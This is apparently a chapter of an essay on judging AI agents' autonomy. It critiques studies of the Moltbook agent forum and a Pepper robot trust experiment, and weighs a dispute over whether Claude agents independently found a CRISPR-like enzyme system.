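If apparent autonomy alone affects trust, people should trust the same robot differently depending on who they believe controls it. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues tested this with the humanoid robot Pepper in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*. They told 16 participants that Pepper acted independently and 17 that a person controlled it. In fact, an experimenter controlled it for both groups.

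Each participant imagined looking after a friend's house, where Pepper asked to see an identity document, to help feed and water the cat, to play a Sudoku puzzle and to dance. The second group also saw the control room, and an experimenter came in before each task to adjust the robot and announce that it was ready.

Participants who thought Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere than the other group did, at 6.36 on average compared with 5.16 (*p* = 0.038). The two groups did not differ significantly in how capable, reliable and ethical they rated it, or in how they behaved. For example, 13 of the 16 who thought it was autonomous showed their identity document, compared with 12 of 17 in the other group, and about half or slightly fewer in each group agreed to dance.

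The evidence that belief about autonomy affected trust is thin, though it makes sense that sincerity was the rating that changed, since a puppet's words come from someone else. Even if belief about autonomy had no effect on trust, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time. The visits to adjust the robot may also have made it seem less sincere, whatever participants thought about its autonomy. None of the questionnaires included a question about whether participants believed what they had heard about who was in control.

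The lack of a difference in behaviour is no more reliable a finding. With groups this small, only a very large difference would have shown up. Fallahi and colleagues also point out that people in short experiments tend to do what a robot asks because they see complying as part of participating. The experiment provides some evidence that a label can change people's opinion of a robot, but little evidence about whether it would change how far they rely on one.

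### Moltbook

In late January 2026 a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents only. People could read it but were supposed to post only through their agents. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent running on its owner's machine and wakes it at set intervals (its *heartbeat*). Within days, agents' accounts had posted discussions of whether the agents were conscious, the announcement of a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, and manifestos against humanity. Many people took these posts as a sign that machines had begun to develop purposes of their own.

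Security researchers at the company Wiz soon gave reasons for doubt. They found that the forum's database was open to anyone, and that the 1.5 million agents it claimed belonged to some 17,000 human accounts, an average of about 88 each. The same flaw let people post directly as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of the activity came from the agents themselves.

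The method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any time. Li measured the irregularity of each account's posting with the *coefficient of variation*:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours between posts. The mean gap is 4 hours, and the coefficient of variation is only about 0.1 because the gaps hardly vary. Another account leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Its mean gap is also 4 hours, but its coefficient is well over 1. Li applied this measure to 9,838 accounts with at least five posts.

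| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of classifiable accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares exclude about 82 per cent of the forum's 55,932 accounts, which posted too rarely for Li to classify. Accounts with clear signs of a timer therefore make up less than 3 per cent of the total.

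### Why an agent on a timer may post irregularly

A regular heartbeat does not guarantee regular posts, because an agent may wake up, read the forum and post nothing. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. The average number of wake-ups from one post to the next is 1/*p*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

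coefficient of variation = √(1 − *p*)

If the agent posts on half of its wake-ups, its coefficient is about 0.71, and Li's method classes it as unclear. The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts only when it has something to say therefore looks less autonomous than one that posts every time.

That alone can't push the coefficient above 1, but shutting a laptop overnight can. Suppose an agent runs on its owner's laptop and posts every hour from 8 in the morning until 11 at night, when she shuts it. Each day has fifteen one-hour gaps between posts and one nine-hour gap. The coefficient is about 1.3, which classifies the agent as "human-influenced", though the owner has never suggested a post. Lewis lists other innocent causes of irregular posting, such as replies to mentions and limits on how often an agent may contact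 the server, and concludes that regular timing can be decisive but irregular timing is only evidence.

Other data confirm that automated accounts can be highly irregular. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of a 40-day period. Counting both posts and comments, they found that 99 of the 100 had a coefficient of 0.7 or more, which they classed as irregular. Yet these accounts typically acted every few minutes or faster. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person to do by hand. The accounts acted in bursts followed by long silences, as a program does when it sends messages in batches.

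Estimates of human control depend heavily on the test used. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) looks for accounts that seldom post overnight, go silent for more than 12 hours, post very unevenly from hour to hour or post almost only at weekends. These criteria mark 8.8 per cent of its sample as possibly under human control, while Li's threshold, a coefficient above 1, marks 20.1 per cent of the same sample. Either figure could be wrong, since an owner closing their laptop would affect both tests.

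The method can also misclassify human-written posts as autonomous. An owner could write her own posts and have a program release one every four hours. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat, though they would lose some flexibility by doing so.

### The shutdown test

Li had no accounts whose operators were known, so the method had to be checked another way. In the first version of the paper, dated 7 February, Li compared timing with three other signs of human involvement: who owned an account, what it posted, and whether its name belonged to a numbered series. Accounts with irregular timing posted more promotion and similar material, and were more likely to belong to people whose Twitter accounts had no followers (28.5 per cent of the most irregular, against 18.3 per cent of the most regular). Both relationships were weak, and there was no clear trend for numbered names.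 For the second version, dated 12 February, Li used data from more days and scored content by simple patterns in the text. Neither content nor ownership was significantly associated with timing in that version.

Li thinks this is because timing, content and ownership measure different aspects of human involvement. Li may be right, but then content and ownership no longer support the claim that timing reveals who is in control. The main remaining support is a natural experiment. After the security breach, the forum went offline for 44 hours by Li's count, and when it returned all owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first, as one would expect if timing identifies them.

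The 36.9 per cent comes from the first version, where Li classified 7,807 accounts with at least three posts and found 2,877 of them irregular. The second version required five posts, ignored comments and covered a longer period, which changed the classification. It gives 54.8 per cent for irregular accounts, but still repeats the 87.7 per cent, the 36.9 per cent and the test statistic (551.76) from the first version. To correct the comparison, Li would have to reclassify the early returners by the new rules. If the result were still 87.7 per cent, the difference would shrink from about 51 percentage points to 33.

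A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself makes accounts look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for ten days, except for a 44-hour gap when the forum was down. With 50 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44, its mean interval is about 4.8 hours and its standard deviation about 5.5, so its coefficient of variation is about 1.2. Li's method would classify this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Accounts that posted both before the shutdown and just after it have this gap in their records, while those that posted only before or only after do not. Early returners would therefore tend to look irregular even if nobody had prompted them.

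Li removed intervals of under a second but does not describe removing the gap left by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, it could account for much of the result. It might also help explain why Li found a far higher share of regular accounts in short periods after the restart (47.9 per cent from 3 to 6 February) than over the whole two weeks, though accounts tend to look more regular over short periods anyway. Li attributes the 47.9 per cent figure to timer-driven agents resuming before human operators did, which contradicts the conclusion that human-operated agents came back first.

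The dates are uncertain too. Li's methods section dates the shutdown from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. In the introduction, the forum goes offline on 1 February, which fits a length of 44 hours if the time of day is right. Either way, the outage may not have been complete, because Li's data include comments from 2 February and Lewis quotes a post from that day.

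Even a flawless version of the test would mainly show which owners were paying attention. Every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, and one who checks the forum every hour will do so sooner than one who has forgotten about it. An attentive owner may also be more likely to write her agent's posts, but she may check often only because she enjoys reading them.

### Where the viral themes came from

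Li also searched for the first appearance of six themes that had attracted attention and compared how common each was before the breach and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in its share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
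| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the forum |
| A secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but this finding is weak because Li could classify only four of the six first accounts, and only 15.3 per cent of all classifiable accounts count as autonomous. If four classifiable accounts were chosen at random, there would be about a 51 per cent chance (0.847⁴) that none were autonomous.

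The declines after the restart are also ambiguous. Li takes them as evidence that the themes needed people to keep them going, except for the decline in talk of "my human", which Li attributes to a disruption to the forum's own suggestions. New accounts could also have contributed. About two-thirds of all the accounts first posted after Li's initial study period, so the early accounts' favourite subjects would have made up a smaller share of posts even if those accounts had posted as before.

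The theme of consciousness shows how hard it is to attribute a post to a person or a machine. Li traces the theme to a 28 January post about error correction in several fields, and considers the post consistent with careful human writing. The post appears to be by an agent called Dominus, which Lewis also studied. That same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A person can't type that fast, so software was submitting at least some of its comments. The timestamps don't rule out that Dominus's owner suggested the original post and left the comments to the agent.

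Li is probably right about some of the most famous material. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. Tracing a single post to its source provides more convincing evidence than a coefficient does.

### Whose goals the agents pursued

Even if the timing method identified every account that ran on a timer without prompting, it would test only for direct help, as blocking the delivery robot's radio link does. It would not test for discretion or the source of the agents' goals.

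Moltbook agents follow text files that their owners write or edit. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files specify an agent's beliefs, personality, posting rules and patterns of engagement, though some owners leave more open than others. An owner could write "argue that machines are conscious" in such a file, set the timer and leave the agent alone for two weeks. The agent would post regularly, and Li's method would class it as autonomous, even though its owner had chosen the opinion it expressed.

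Researchers' own agents are a clear example because the researchers know how they set them up. The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) woke every 20 minutes and followed the same seven-step routine, starting with a check for notifications and replies to comments. When a session failed, someone restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. Those restarts could make the timing less regular without affecting what the agents wrote, while the regular sessions followed a routine that people had designed in advance. Li suggests testing the timing method in an experiment where researchers know which agents people have prompted. Agents like these would suit that experiment well.

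The forum also directed the agents. OpenClaw agents periodically fetched a list of instructions from Moltbook's server and worked through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the forum's instruction files and found six changes during their study. Limits enforced by the forum changed the agents' behaviour immediately, but advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the list. A burst of activity on Moltbook might therefore result from an edit to a file that thousands of agents read, rather than from an owner's prompt or an agent's initiative.

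These findings fit Huber's point that autonomy is a relation between an agent and particular outside influences. A Moltbook agent might act independently of its owner from hour to hour but still depend on the file she wrote last month and on the forum's latest instructions.

### Claims of spontaneous social order

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe the forum's first days very differently in *Agents in the Wild*. They studied 27,269 agents over nine days and report that the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. They compare this with the millennia that human societies took.

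The evidence for these institutions came from keyword searches, which found 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of the economy. But agents can write about governments and economies without having either, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about both. The religion is a better case, since it had a name, five tenets and its own community on the forum. However, that community had only 51 subscribers and 153 posts, and Li traces its founding to an account with irregular timing.

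Zhang and colleagues report much evidence against the agents having formed a society. Only 4.1 per cent of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, and 88.8 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. About 13.7 per cent of agents shared signs of coordination, such as similar names or duplicate posts, and one operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. Activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively, which is hard to reconcile with the word "spontaneously". The peak could also mean that many agents ran on computers that their owners turned off at night.

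Other researchers found little sign that the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents ignored feedback from the community, did not adapt to the agents they interacted with, and produced no lasting leaders. An agent's writing seemed to depend on its underlying model or its initial prompt. If so, thousands of agents could write similar things about consciousness or government without persuading one another, because they run on similar models and read similar instructions. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) notes that some commentators thought the forum resembled a small set of bots repeating themselves.

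There is therefore little evidence for a society of agents with purposes of their own, but the evidence doesn't suggest that people typed most of the posts either. Lewis examined an agent called eudaemon_0 that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of these, each over 700 characters long, came less than a millisecond apart, so software must have submitted them and probably wrote them. Most likely, a typical active agent was a program that wrote and posted on subjects and within limits that people had set, with its owner stepping in occasionally. If so, people who saw the posts as the agents' own work were partly right that the agents acted without direct help, but mostly wrong that the goals were the agents' own.

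### A disputed enzyme discovery

Records matter even more when the autonomous work is a scientific discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

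According to CNN's October 2026 report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

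The overlap has at least three possible explanations besides deliberate copying. The agents may have reached the same result independently, since the DNA databases are public. Information from the Copenhagen team's conversations may have entered the model. Or people who knew which kinds of enzyme were promising may have pointed the agents towards them. Anthropic responded to the second explanation by saying that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, as The New York Times reported in September 2026 in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. If both statements are true, a leak is unlikely, but they don't show how closely people directed the search, because a biologist could have a good idea of where to look without reading any transcripts.

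Anthropic and Mestre could both be right. Suppose that before the search began, staff chose the databases, described the features of an interesting enzyme and wrote a program to rank the candidates. The agents then ran for 21 hours without interruption. None of that preparation would count as direct help, so the agents would be fully autonomous on the first criterion. But the directive would have left them much less discretion than "find something new", and people would have made many of the decisions that scientists usually get credit for. If all 950 agents ran throughout, they worked 19,950 hours in total, but that figure measures how much they searched, not who decided what to search for.

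Different records would answer different parts of the dispute.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Every instruction to the agents, including system prompts and earlier drafts, with dates | How much the directive left open, and whether it already described the enzyme |
| The choice of databases, filters and ranking rules, and who made it | Whether people had narrowed the search before it began |
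| Every message, correction or restart by a person during the 21 hours | Whether the agents had direct help |
| The agents' queries, notes and rejected candidates, in order | Whether they worked their way to the result or went straight to it |
| All earlier runs, and the full list of candidates from the final one | Whether people repeated the search until it worked, or picked out the important result themselves |
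| The model's training data and the access logs for the Copenhagen conversations | Whether the unpublished work could have reached the model or the staff |
| The Copenhagen team's dated files and its conversations with Claude | How closely the two findings match, and which came first |

The instructions and the list of candidates are probably the most important of these. If the instructions asked only for unusual enzyme systems and the agents ranked this one first, Mestre's suspicion would look weak. If the instructions named the relevant family of enzymes, or a biologist spotted the system among hundreds of candidates, he would be largely right. An outside reviewer would have to see the complete records from both sides, because each has an interest in the answer and the Copenhagen files are unpublished. The reviewer could then remove every specific hint from the instructions and repeat the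 search with the original version of the model, which could not have learned of the discovery from the news. Several successful runs would show that the agents did not need the hints.
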